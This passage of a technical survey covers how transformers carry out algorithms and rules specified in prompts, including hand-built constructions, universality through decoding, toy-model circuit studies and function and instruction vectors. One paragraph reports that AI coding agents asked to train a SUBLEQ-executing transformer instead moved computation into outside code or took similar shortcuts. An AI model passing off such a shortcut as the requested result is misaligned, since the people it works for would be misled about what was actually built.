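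The August 2025 version also multiplied the result by x, which gives the quantity needed for gradient descent, the standard method for reducing a model's errors step by step. Suppose w = 2, x = 3 and y = 5. The prediction is 6 and the error is 1, so for half the squared error the gradient is 1 × 3 = 3. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 1.7, and the new prediction of 5.1 is closer to 5. The head would carry out this learning step in its activations, without changing its own weights.

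In the *prompt-programmable mode*, the algorithm is in the prompt too. A single two-layer attention module with fixed weights can emulate every algorithm that one softmax attention head can implement. If X is the input, the head to be emulated computes

W_V X softmax((W_K X)ᵀ W_Q X)

where W_Q and W_K determine what the head looks for and W_V what it copies. The prompt contains X and every entry of these three matrices. Heads in the first layer reconstruct the products W_K X, W_Q X and W_V X approximately, and the second layer applies attention to the results. To switch algorithms, the user replaces the matrices in the prompt.

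The proof assumes that all the numbers lie within known limits, and greater precision requires more heads. In the August 2025 version, each row of a matrix needs

H = 2(b − a) / ((n − 2)ε)

heads, rounded up, where n is the number of tokens, ε is the permitted error in the reconstruction, and a and b are the limits of the range covered. With 102 tokens, a range from −1 to 1 and an error of 0.001, H is 40. For matrices with 64 rows, the first layer would then need 3 × 64 × 40 = 7,680 heads. The prompt does not get longer in this construction, but each token gets wider, because it has to carry two copies of all three matrices. If the input has 64 numbers per token, the full prompt has almost 25,000. No user could type such a prompt, since it consists of exact numerical vectors instead of words.

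In these theorems, a transformer is "fixed" only after the designer has set the precision, the input size and the range of the numbers, and then chosen the weights. After that, the prompt alone selects the algorithm. In the August 2025 version, the result for statistical methods covers any finite collection of algorithms chosen in advance. The theorem does not provide one module that reaches every precision.

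For the accompanying experiments, the researchers trained a single six-head attention layer on three statistical methods instead of using the constructed layer. They then froze it and compared it with separate layers for each method. Its average squared error was slightly lower for lasso and linear regression, but higher for ridge regression, at 0.071 compared with 0.004 for the specialised layer. All three methods were in the training data, so the experiments show that one layer can switch between algorithms it was trained on, but not that it can run a new one from its description.

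Kim and colleagues cover a wider class of functions by putting a whole MLP into the prompt. Each position in the prompt stores a fragment of that MLP, such as one row of a weight matrix. Attention fetches the fragments for the current step, the transformer's own MLP does the arithmetic, and successive layers carry out successive steps. MLPs can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, so this transformer can too. Their main theorem states that one set of weights works for every such function and every level of error. But in the proposition behind it, the transformer's size can depend on the error and the depth of the target network, so the proposition proves less than the theorem states.

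*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) proves that such a prompt is long enough if its number of vectors is twice the sum of the ranks of the target network's weight matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. For a network with ranks of 10, 10 and 1, 42 prompt vectors are enough. These vectors can again contain arbitrary numbers. If the prompt is instead ordinary text with a vocabulary of V tokens, there are only V^L prompts of length L, so they can specify at most V^L different functions.

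The prompt's influence on the first layer is also limited. When a word in the user's text attends to two other words in that text, the ratio between the two first-layer attention weights depends only on the three words and their positions. The word can also attend to instructions placed before the text, but these leave the ratio unchanged if positions are measured relative to each other. Petrov (2025), in an Oxford thesis, examines such limits of prompting and still finds that transformers can approximate whole classes of functions through the prompt alone. This is possible because information from the prompt can be added to the words' representations in one layer and change how the words attend to each other in the next.

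### Joining prompts for subprograms

If one prompt makes a fixed transformer reverse a list and another makes it shift letters, joining the prompts might make it do both in sequence. Hu, Chen and colleagues, in *Universality, Composition Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation All In-Context*, prove that concatenating the prompts for simple subprograms can make the same transformer execute their composition. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation*, presented at ICML 2026, has separate theorems for composition in a single pass and over several passes. According to Chen (2026), in *DeepThink*, the functions must have bounded domains and be Lipschitz, which means that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The designer also has to set the accuracy and the number of composed steps before fixing the transformer.

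Kim and colleagues give a general bound that helps to explain these conditions. If step t adds an error of at most εₜ, and step s multiplies earlier errors by at most Lₛ, the total error after T steps is at most

Σₜ εₜ · Lₜ₊₁ · Lₜ₊₂ · … · L_T

If each of 20 steps adds an error of 0.001 and every L is 1, the total error is at most 0.02. If every L is 2, the bound rises to about 1,049, which is useless for most purposes. Loom avoids this problem by resetting its digits after every instruction. A language model does something similar when it writes a token, because choosing one token discards any error too small to change the choice. It has no built-in correction like this within a single pass, so a long composition should be easier when the model can write down intermediate results.

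The composition theorems prove that a transformer could work as the assembly account describes. The combined program works even though nobody prepared the weights for that combination. But the designers ensured that each subprogram produces output in a form the next can use. It is unclear whether trained models do this, and the limited success of open models at combining skills from their prompts suggests that training does not guarantee it.

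### Universal computation through decoding

The results above all concern transformers with specially designed weights. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) proves that an existing language model, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, can simulate any computer program if it generates text repeatedly under a suitable procedure.

They used a *Lag system*, a simple model of computation that works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. If the string is "xyz" and the rule for "xy" adds "w", the next string is "yzw". With the right rules, a Lag system can simulate a universal Turing machine, and thus any other computer. Their system has 249 symbols and 1,857 rules.

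The model's system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every input, lists all the rules. Ordinary software passes the model two symbols at a time and adds its answer to the end of the string, which can grow far beyond what the model could read at once. Lewandowski and colleagues found a prompt that worked through automated trial and error, using the model's earlier mistakes as feedback. They removed all randomness from the output and tested the model on all 1,857 rules, and it got every one right.

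This finite check is enough to prove universality because every request consists of the same system prompt and one of the 1,857 pairs that Lewandowski and colleagues tested. Errors cannot accumulate as they do when models write out long solutions. But the model only looks up a pair in a table and copies the result. The string contains the program to be simulated, and the software around the model keeps the process going.

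Lewandowski and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. These networks cannot follow written rules, so they received no system prompt. The researchers kept the weights fixed and trained only a codebook, which represents each symbol of the Lag system as a vector, so that the network would turn every pair of symbols into the right output. They tried attention networks, recurrent networks and a third design that updates a small internal network as it processes input, with 30 random starting points. Once the vectors had 64 dimensions, every run succeeded.

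The codebook may contribute some of the computation, because training adjusts its 16,000 coordinates (64 for each of 250 symbols, including one that means "stop") to fit the 1,857 rules. The result therefore does not show that an untrained network can follow a description of new rules. But the network still has to turn each pair into the right output using parts that were not trained to do so.

Other proofs reach similar conclusions for untrained transformers with random weights. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) shows that for each function in a broad class of fairly smooth functions, there is almost certainly a prompt that makes a random transformer approximate it. The prompt consists of numerical vectors, and longer prompts allow greater accuracy. In *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026), the program is in the embedding, the step that converts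 tokens into vectors. Changing only this step can almost certainly make a random transformer simulate other transformers.

If untrained networks are universal too, universality is not evidence for or against a model having learned general parts in training. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves *programmability*, or how easily a user can find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour. They also argue that one can in principle blame the prompt when a language model fails at a task, because some prompt for that task must exist. But that prompt might be a long encoding for a universal Turing machine, with outside software to run the loop. A model that fails at "reverse the word, then shift the letters" may still lack an internal mechanism that these words can trigger.

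### Finding the weights by training

After the 2023 looped-transformer design, one of Papailiopoulos's students tried to train a transformer to execute SUBLEQ. Training data were unlimited, because a conventional program could generate any number of memory states and compute the next state for each. The attempt failed, and the group gave up after a couple of weeks.

Papailiopoulos later gave the problem to two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. Both tried ordinary training first and failed. Codex then moved parts of the computation into conventional program code around the transformer. Claude Code took a similar shortcut, then built a SUBLEQ computer by setting the weights of a standard transformer by hand, which needed only four layers.

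With more guidance from Papailiopoulos, Claude Code did train one, an ordinary six-layer transformer with 4.9 million parameters. It simulates a machine with 32 memory cells that hold whole numbers from −128 to 127. Papailiopoulos suggested splitting numbers into bytes, which reduced the vocabulary from about 65,000 tokens to 256, and considers this perhaps the most important change. An instruction changes only two of the 33 positions in the input, so a model that copies everything gets about 94% of positions right without learning to compute. Claude Code therefore gave errors at the positions that change 100 times as much weight in training.

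The model was trained only on examples of single instructions. It then executed single instructions correctly in all of about 3,700 new states. It also ran programs for multiplication, division, square roots and Fibonacci numbers, and got more than 99.5% of about 800 test cases right. The longest correct run, which found the square root of 100, took 61 steps. Some individual steps from multiplication programs had appeared in training, but no complete runs had. Almost all of the errors occurred when the model copied memory cells that should have stayed the same.

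*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) reports a similar success with MicroPy, a small programming language. A transformer trained to predict the next token in records of randomly generated programs then executed programs written by people, with every token correct. The random programs covered every type of operation, though the human-written programs used those operations in different proportions. The human-written programs also had to fit within a fixed length.

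Training can therefore produce an interpreter, at least for a small machine or language. In both experiments the data consisted of correct executions, and a model could do well on all of them only by learning the rules of the language. Language models mostly learn from text written for other purposes, where they can often learn the usual answer to a familiar task without executing anything. Correct outputs also don't reveal how a trained interpreter is organised internally. A model that runs SUBLEQ perfectly might have a single subtraction part, as Loom does, or many overlapping parts that each handle some of the cases.

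## What small transformers learn when trained on rules given in context

Researchers who want to see how a network carries out a new rule often train a small one from scratch. A program generates all the training data, so the experimenter can check which rules, symbols and combinations it contained, which is seldom possible for a commercial model. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) uses small models for this reason, to rule out contamination, memorisation and unknown training text as explanations. In its task, predicting new cases from their similarity to training examples provably fails. A transformer still learned the cases left out of training. Its accuracy on them stayed at the baseline until it did well on the cases it was trained on, then rose sharply.

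An experimenter can also train the same network many times, changing only one property of the data. If the network's internal mechanism changes too, the change in the data caused it.

### A rule shown in one example

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers on a task with two rules. Each prompt contains a complete three-token example and the first two tokens of another, which the model must finish. Under the ABA rule, the third token repeats the first, so the answer to "cup dog cup sun pen" is "sun". Under the ABB rule, the third token repeats the second, so the answer to "cup dog dog sun pen" is "pen". The tokens are normally chosen at random for each prompt, so no single token reveals the rule. The standard model had the same design as GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

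A model could solve this task by representing the rule itself or by learning many facts about particular tokens. To tell these apart, Li and Webb looked at the third token, where the two rules first differ. At each layer they averaged the residual stream there over 1,000 ABA prompts, which gave a vector e_A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts, which gave e_B. Both sets used the same tokens, so the difference between the averages should reflect only the rule. They then gave the model new ABA prompts and changed the residual stream z at the third token, in every layer at once:

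z ← z − e_A + e_B

For ABB prompts they swapped e_A and e_B. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts where the altered model gives the answer the other rule requires, such as "pen" instead of "sun". A high flip rate means the model represents the rule in much the same form regardless of the tokens, and that this representation affects the answer. If accuracy is high but the flip rate is low, the model probably solves the task another way.

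Li and Webb measured the flip rate when each model first reached 95% accuracy, and found that it depended strongly on the training data:

| Property of the training data | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Share of tokens that always play the same role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |
| Vocabulary, with two rules | 100 tokens: 5% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
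| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | Two: 5% | Ten: 95% |

The first row is weak evidence about mechanisms, because models trained on very few prompts also failed on new ones. The second row is more informative, since all of those models did almost perfectly on ordinary test prompts. When every token always plays the same role, the third token is enough to identify the rule, and the model can memorise which tokens are As and which are Bs. When Li and Webb reversed the roles to test this, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while models with a much larger vocabulary still succeeded. The ten rules in the last row used five-token patterns such as ABCBA, so example length changed along with the number of rules.

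Vocabulary size probably matters because it affects how often each example appears in training. With 100 tokens, there are only 100 × 99 × 2 = 19,800 possible three-token examples, so each appears about a hundred times in 2 million training prompts. A network could learn what to do with each one separately. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 200 million possible examples, and most never appear in training.

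Models with small vocabularies eventually developed the general representation. Their flip rate rose sharply long after their accuracy had levelled off. This resembles *grokking*, in which a network moves from a memorised solution to a general one long after it has mastered its training data. A much smaller model, with two layers and half a million parameters, skipped the statistical shortcut. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, its flip rate was already 96% when its accuracy levelled off, compared with 0% for the 12-layer model. Li and Webb suggest that the small model didn't have the capacity for the shortcut.

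In the standard model, three attention heads in the first layer attend from the third token back to the token it repeats. Their outputs are similar for all examples of the same rule, whatever the tokens. At the final position, the residual stream holds the two candidate answers in separate subspaces, one for role A and one for role B. Under one of the rules, the middle layers rotate these subspaces so that the right candidate ends up where the output layer reads it. Large pretrained models identify such rules with similar heads, but apply them with additional kinds of attention heads that did not form here.

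Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer one at a time, and finally attention. A plain MLP that received all the tokens at once reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach top accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. In this task, the data mattered more than the architecture. But each token always had the same position, which makes the task easier for an MLP. The intervention also altered the MLP's entire hidden state, so it does not show where the network represents the rule.

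This mechanism works on new tokens, but it may not work on new rules. Both rules appeared in training, so the example only determines which of the two stored procedures the model applies.

### Recognising a known rule or inferring a new one

Gibson and colleagues did give new rules to the networks they trained on sequences of symbols. Each rule was a *Markov chain*, a table of the probabilities of each next symbol after each current one. With ten symbols, the table has 100 entries. Depending on how many rules the training data contained, the networks formed a circuit for retrieving stored rules or one for inferring new ones.

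The circuit that infers new rules is a statistical form of the induction head. It averages the symbols that followed each earlier occurrence of the current symbol. If the current symbol is A, and B followed seven of its ten earlier occurrences, the circuit gives B a probability of about 70%.

The circuit that recognises known rules starts with pairs of neighbouring symbols. The first attention layer and its MLP turn each pair into a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and the second MLP combines the average φ with the current symbol to make a prediction:

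φₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

prediction = ψ(sₙ, φₙ)

Here sₙ is the current symbol and ψ is the second MLP, which has in effect stored the tables. Gibson and colleagues call φ a *task vector* because it identifies the chain. When they replaced the task vector from one chain with one from another, the network predicted according to the second chain. This is a small-scale example of selection, which has an advantage over inference because recognising a familiar chain takes fewer symbols than estimating its probabilities.

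However, a network can have a task vector without selecting a stored chain. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that could only encode pairs, average the encodings and decode the average. After training on enough different chains, and with a task vector of about 100 dimensions or more, it also made nearly optimal predictions for new chains. Transplanting a task vector can therefore change the task whether or not the network selects a stored chain. To tell the two apart, they tested what information could be read from the vector. In the memorising transformer, it indicated which stored chain was likely, not the transition probabilities.

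In their standard setup, the outcome depended on which circuit the network learned first. With fewer than about 94 chains, networks memorised them. Near that threshold, depending on their random starting weights, networks either formed an induction head fairly early or still had none after 50,000 training steps. Slowing the induction circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the second MLP the chain's identity raised it about tenfold. Gibson and colleagues estimate, by extrapolation, that networks stop replacing the general solution with stored chains at about 7,000 chains, when the task vector and the MLP that decodes it can no longer store them all reliably.

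### Functions and operations defined in the prompt

A user's instruction usually defines an operation to carry out, unlike a Markov chain, which the model has to estimate. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, trained a small transformer on prompts that define both symbols and functions. A prompt might state that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The model must work out that S outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second, so the answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue". The model correctly answered 94% of the test prompts, none of which had the same combination of colours and functions as a training prompt.

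Tang and colleagues traced a circuit that tracks positions. Some heads link each colour in the definition to the position of its symbol, which turns "pink blue pink" into "third, first, third". Other heads attach positions to the new arguments, so red becomes "first" and blue becomes "third". An output head then matches the two sets of positions and copies the colours. Swapping the positions of the new arguments inside the circuit moved the output head's attention to the wrong colour, as expected, but the model's accuracy fell only to 76%, partly because other heads do similar work.

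With two arguments and outputs of two to five colours, there are at most 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 60 functions of this kind. The 10,000 training prompts almost certainly included all of them, so the model could have stored a circuit for each. But Tang and colleagues could not identify the function with linear probes on any of the activations they tested. This suggests that the model followed the definition in the prompt rather than retrieving a stored function. They found a similar circuit in a second model, whose functions had up to five arguments and up to 16 colours in the output. With five arguments and 16 output colours, there are about 150 billion possible patterns, far too many to learn separately.

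The circuit is narrow, however. The model had learned to execute any rearrangement written in one format, but when Tang and colleagues changed "A S B" to "S A B", performance dropped to chance.

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, tested a four-layer transformer on rules that were missing from its training. Their prompts list results of an operation on a group, a set whose elements combine according to certain laws, like the hours on a clock. The symbols change meaning from prompt to prompt. Suppose a group has three elements, k, b and d, and the prompt states that bb = d and bk = b. Then bd must be k, because in a group b cannot give the same result with two different elements. The transformer was nearly perfect even on eight-element groups absent from its training. It failed on *magmas*, in which any table of results is allowed, but there the known results may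 give no information about the missing one.

One attention head did much of the copying. It copied a result when the same problem or its reverse (db for bd) had appeared earlier. When one symbol in the problem was the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged, another head raised the scores of both symbols and the copying head lowered the score of the identity. The copying head is therefore reused, but it is not clearly general-purpose, because it raises a symbol's score in one case and lowers it in another. The model solved only about 60% of problems that required it to chain several results, so its success on new groups did not extend to every consequence of the group laws.

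### Following a chain of references

In many procedures, the result of one step determines where to look next. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied this in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* using 17-line programs. A shorter example would be "k = 2", "j = k", "w = j", followed by a request for the value of w. The model has to go from w to j to k to 2 and ignore other variables. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 programs, with chains of up to four steps.

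The model's accuracy stayed at about 12% at first, when it had learned only that the answer was a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the model had learned to give the number on the first or second line. This shortcut worked well because long chains often started there. Much later, accuracy rose above 99.9% on programs the model had not been trained on.

Wu, Geiger and Millière traced the final mechanism by changing the number at the start of a chain and patching the resulting activations into the original run. When the number was not on the first line of the program, it generally moved from one line of the chain to the next over several layers. The same head helped with the second and third steps, although the trace became unclear in four-step chains. They also found separate subspaces for numbers and variable names. Swapping only the number subspace changed the answer as predicted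 in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name subspace did so in 87%.

These results fit the assembly account better than the selection account. The program determines which positions exchange information, while the heads that move that information stay largely the same. But when the number was on the first line, the model usually still took the old shortcut, sending the number straight to the final position in an early layer instead of following the chain. So a correct answer to a three-step program does not by itself show that the model carried out three steps.

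Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first tested pretrained models in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*. They gave Llama2-7B statements such as "[A] is a species in the genus [B]" and "The genus [B] belongs to the family [C]", with invented names, and asked for A's family. The model did well when these were the only statements. When the prompt also contained a second, irrelevant chain, the model's probability of giving the right family fell by about half, and it was nearly as likely to name the family from the irrelevant chain. Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also failed with distractors. All three are small models from 2023 and 2024 that had to answer immediately, so their near-chance results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

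To study the failure, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with one head per layer on sequences that contained five such chains. After about 400 training steps, it guessed among the five end points. It could rule out the middle items because each appeared as the end of one statement and the start of another. After about 800 steps, its accuracy rose abruptly and was soon nearly perfect.

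The final circuit uses one layer for preparation and one for each step. The first layer stores the start of each statement at the position of its end. In the second layer, the last token (A) attends to the position that stores A and copies B from it. The third layer uses B to retrieve C in the same way. A theoretical construction needs fewer layers for long chains, but training did not produce it. To test whether this circuit caused the jump in accuracy, Guo and colleagues built a simplified model of it with only three adjustable numbers, one for each layer, and left out the guessing mechanism. Training this model produced the same kind of abrupt change without the guessing stage.

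A network that performs one step per layer runs out of layers on long chains unless it writes down intermediate results, so a longer procedure could fail even if each part works.

### Training conditions that favour general mechanisms

Varied data had the clearest effect in these experiments. Gibson and colleagues varied the number of rules, while *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied how widely the training tasks were spread. Each task was a linear function, which can be pictured as a point on a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole, and the test tasks came from around the opposite pole. A transformer trained on a small cap learned a specialised solution that failed outside it. When the cap extended to about 120 degrees from its pole, the transformer also succeeded on the test tasks. This threshold was about the same for every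 number of dimensions tested.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also found that training on diverse tasks let networks generalise to regions that the training distribution never covered. It made training faster too, because the network first learned what the tasks had in common and could then learn their differences quickly. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) confirmed that a sharp threshold separates memorising training tasks from generalising, and that the choice of test tasks does not affect where it lies. In all this work the new tasks belonged to the same broad family as the old ones, so the results do not show that a network that can infer any linear function has also learned to do something as different as reversing a word.

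Training data for an interpreter may need to cover every operation more than it needs to include many whole programs. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, each training example was a single step, such as looking up a variable or choosing a branch, and the data generator deliberately produced rare combinations of circumstances. Outside software removed finished intermediate work from the text, so no input exceeded 4,096 tokens. The model executed programs with up to 7,552 steps, about 60 times as many as the longest training program. The result comes from one training run in one fixed format.

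Shortcuts hinder the learning of general mechanisms for as long as they improve the model's predictions. Generating the 17-line programs differently could have made the number on the first line useless as a guess. Li and Webb's reversed roles and Todd and colleagues' changing symbols similarly make memorised associations wrong or useless. But a model can also learn shortcuts on the way to a general solution, so the length of training matters too.

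*Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) reports three such stages in a two-layer attention network with an MLP on top. The network had to infer from four examples which of three tasks applied, then label a new item. The first circuit did not use the examples and reached 30–40% accuracy. The second used only the labels in the examples and reached about 75%. The third connected each item with its label and reached 100%. When the network had several heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly. A large model could therefore go through similar changes even if its learning curve is smooth.

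### From toy tasks to pretrained models

Finding a mechanism in a small model proves that training can produce it, and repeated training runs can show which data cause it to form. Neither result shows that a pretrained language model uses the same mechanism. For example, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracted short, readable programs from transformers trained on individual tasks, and often found them in models that could handle inputs longer than those in training. The paper says it is plausible that language models contain modular sub-programs for different tasks, but does not test this.

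A transformer trained only on ABA and ABB cannot use its rule-detecting heads for arithmetic or translation, so studying it can show that a part works with any token, but not that the part serves unrelated tasks. A language model learns a vast number of tasks with the same weights, which might lead to shared parts or to many specialised circuits and shortcuts. Small models trained on several unrelated kinds of task, with some combinations held back, would be a closer comparison to language models.

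Toy models are most useful for understanding pretrained ones when they lead to testable predictions. Guo and colleagues predicted that if a little training could move Llama2-7B from guessing to following the correct chain, then training with one distracting chain would also help with several. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 prompts with one distractor each, and it then gave the right answer with high probability even with four distractors. Any mechanism that follows the correct chain would pass this behavioural test. Fine-tuning also changed the weights, so the experiment does not show that a prompt alone could have made the original model do the same.

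## How a written instruction is represented and what it switches on

Researchers can study how a prompt specifies a task to a pretrained model by copying activations from one run into another. If a vector from a run that specifies a task makes the model do that task in a run that doesn't, the vector contains enough information to identify the task. It need not contain the procedure, because it might only trigger a computation that the model's weights already encode, much as a program can call a long routine by a short name.

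### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced a method for extracting such vectors from prompts that teach a task by examples. Suppose the task t is to give the opposite of a word, and one prompt is "up: down, wet: dry, early:", to which the answer is "late". They first ran the model on many such prompts and recorded what each attention head added to the residual stream at the last token, where the model is about to answer. If aⱼ(p) is the output of head j on prompt p, its average over the set of prompts P_t is

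āⱼ(t) = (1/|P_t|) Σₚ aⱼ(p)

The prompts are worded differently, so averaging removes much of what is specific to the wording and keeps what the prompts have in common.

They then measured how much each head matters. Shuffling the answers gives prompts such as "up: dry, wet: down, early:", from which the model can no longer work out the task. For each shuffled prompt p̃, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer y:

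effect of head j = P(y | p̃, with aⱼ replaced by āⱼ(t)) − P(y | p̃)

If the probability of "late" rises from 3% to 8%, the head scores 0.05 on that prompt. Todd and colleagues averaged these scores over all prompts and tasks and kept the set A of heads with the highest averages. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this set contained 10 of the 448 heads. The function vector is the sum of their average outputs:

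v_t = Σ āⱼ(t), summed over the heads j in A

Finally, they added v_t to the residual stream h at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers:

h ← h + v_t

When the new prompt contained a query without examples or an instruction (a *zero-shot* prompt), the function vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead of the ten heads' outputs gave only 9.5%. The function vector raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only queries that the model answered correctly when it had ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words "The word 'x' means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x 55% of the time with the antonym vector and 1.5% of the time without it.

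The vector's effect fell sharply when Todd and colleagues added it in the late layers. A vector that simply raised the scores of suitable answer words should still work there, so they concluded that it triggers further nonlinear computation in the layers after it. Antonyms need such computation in any case, because adding the same fixed vector would have to turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", which is possible only if the vector is zero.

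The same ten heads supply the function vector for every task, and only their outputs differ. They mostly attend to the answers in the examples. In every task these heads carry information about the task, but other components may still perform it.

### From examples to instructions

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to written instructions. A large Llama model wrote many instructions for each of 50 datasets, and the researchers used the five that worked best with the model under test. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with uninformative text of similar length and probability. This text was a string of unrelated tokens, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task. They then scored the heads as before and kept the top 20 for instructions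 and the top 20 for examples.

In the best models, the instruction vector raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 85% with the real instructions, so the vector carried much but not all of the information in them.

The models relied mostly on different heads for instructions and for examples. The two top-20 lists shared 7 heads in both the base and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, and 4 in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, although two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average. These counts may understate the overlap, because when many heads each have a small effect, slight differences in measurement can decide which of them reach the top 20. In these four models, the top 20 heads for examples had an average effect 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as that of the top 20 for instructions.

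Davidson and colleagues also took the heads they had found with one kind of prompt, instructions or examples, and used those heads' outputs from the other kind. Accuracy fell in both cases, but usually less when they used the instruction heads' outputs from example prompts. The instruction heads therefore seem to carry more information about tasks taught by examples than the example heads carry about tasks taught by instructions.

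In three of these four models, adding both vectors at once worked better than adding either alone. Adding the same vector twice often worked about as well as adding both, so at least part of the gain came from a stronger push in the same direction. The two vectors may still contain some different information, because the repeated vector matched the pair less often when the experimenters chose the best layer for each model.

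Even among prompts with examples, the function vector for a relation depends heavily on the question format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as antonym and plural, from open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language and multiple-choice questions. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different relations had an average similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same question type.

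The format also affected the model's answers. In one test, the prompt mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". The antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in those prompts began with a bracket.

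Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. These heads were in similar layers to the heads that most affected the answers, but the top five of each kind did not overlap in any of the four models. Vectors built from the new heads favoured "sweet" whichever format they came from. However, they generally had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and hardly any effect on zero-shot prompts. A model can represent a relation in a general form while relying mainly on other, format-dependent heads to produce the answer. Finding a common representation of "reverse the word" across many wordings would therefore not prove that this representation causes the reversal.

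### Instruction vectors

Function vectors come from the end of the prompt, after the model has read the query. Bigoulaeva and colleagues examined an earlier position, the punctuation mark that ends the instruction. The *instruction vector* is the residual stream at this position. It cannot depend on the query, which comes later, because the model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it.

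The experiments used pairs of tasks with identical queries. Given an adjective, the model had to state its comparative form or its antonym, and given an animal, it had to state its typical colour or whether it can fly. Four other tasks came from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models. The models were OLMo-2 1B and 7B, each in three versions. The base version was trained only to predict text. The second version also had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instructions with good answers. The third had SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

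For each query, they ran the model once with the instruction and once with a single filler token in its place. In a third run, they kept the filler but overwrote its residual stream at one or two layers with the instruction vector from the first run. They measured how far the right answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens, using the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on.

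Patching two layers sometimes helped more than the separate effects would predict. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this *superadditivity* and write it as

f(xᵢ ∪ xⱼ) ≥ f(xᵢ) + f(xⱼ)

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the representations at layers i and j, and f is the effect of patching them. The clearest case is the question about flying in the base 1B model. Patching layers 4 and 8 together raised the average reciprocal rank by 0.17, while neither layer alone raised it by more than about 0.05. An experimenter who patched one layer at a time would have underestimated both.

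They report that the inequality holds with statistical significance for all models and tasks, but their statistics do not support this. The values in their appendix match a test that compares the share of samples satisfying the inequality, a number between 0 and 1, with 50 instead of 0.5. Such a test gives a tiny p-value whatever the data. In the object-counting task, the value for layers 3 and 4 of the base 1B model implies that the inequality holds in only about 1 sample in 100.

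Some of the measured effects also contradict the general claim. On a task about metaphors, patching layer 0 of the base 1B model raised the right answer's score by 5.49, and patching layer 1 raised it by 4.96. Patching both raised it by at most 4.86, which is unsurprising because the second patch overwrites most of what the first one changed at that position.

Reciprocal rank can produce superadditivity by itself. Suppose either patch alone moves the answer from 20th place to 10th, and both together move it to 5th. Each patch halves the rank, but the separate gains in reciprocal rank are 0.05 each and the joint gain is 0.15, more than their sum. Superadditivity may still occur, and experimenters should test for it, but these results do not establish it as a general property of instruction vectors.

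The instruction vector also restored only a little of the instruction's effect in many cases. In the SFT and DPO versions of the 1B model, no patch of one or two layers raised the average reciprocal rank on any BigBench task by more than 0.01. The models probably get much of the information they use from other tokens of the instruction.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues collected 200 rephrasings of each instruction and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the task from the vector. The probe was right more than 98% of the time, in base models as well as later versions. But many ways of asking for an antonym contain words such as "opposite", so the probe may have detected the vocabulary. Its accuracy shows that the vectors differ between instructions, but doesn't show that the model uses this information.

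### Tracing paths instead of patching

Patching components individually can give a misleading picture of a circuit if the components have joint effects. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore developed a method that requires no interventions and instead uses the linear paths that make up the forward pass for any single prompt.

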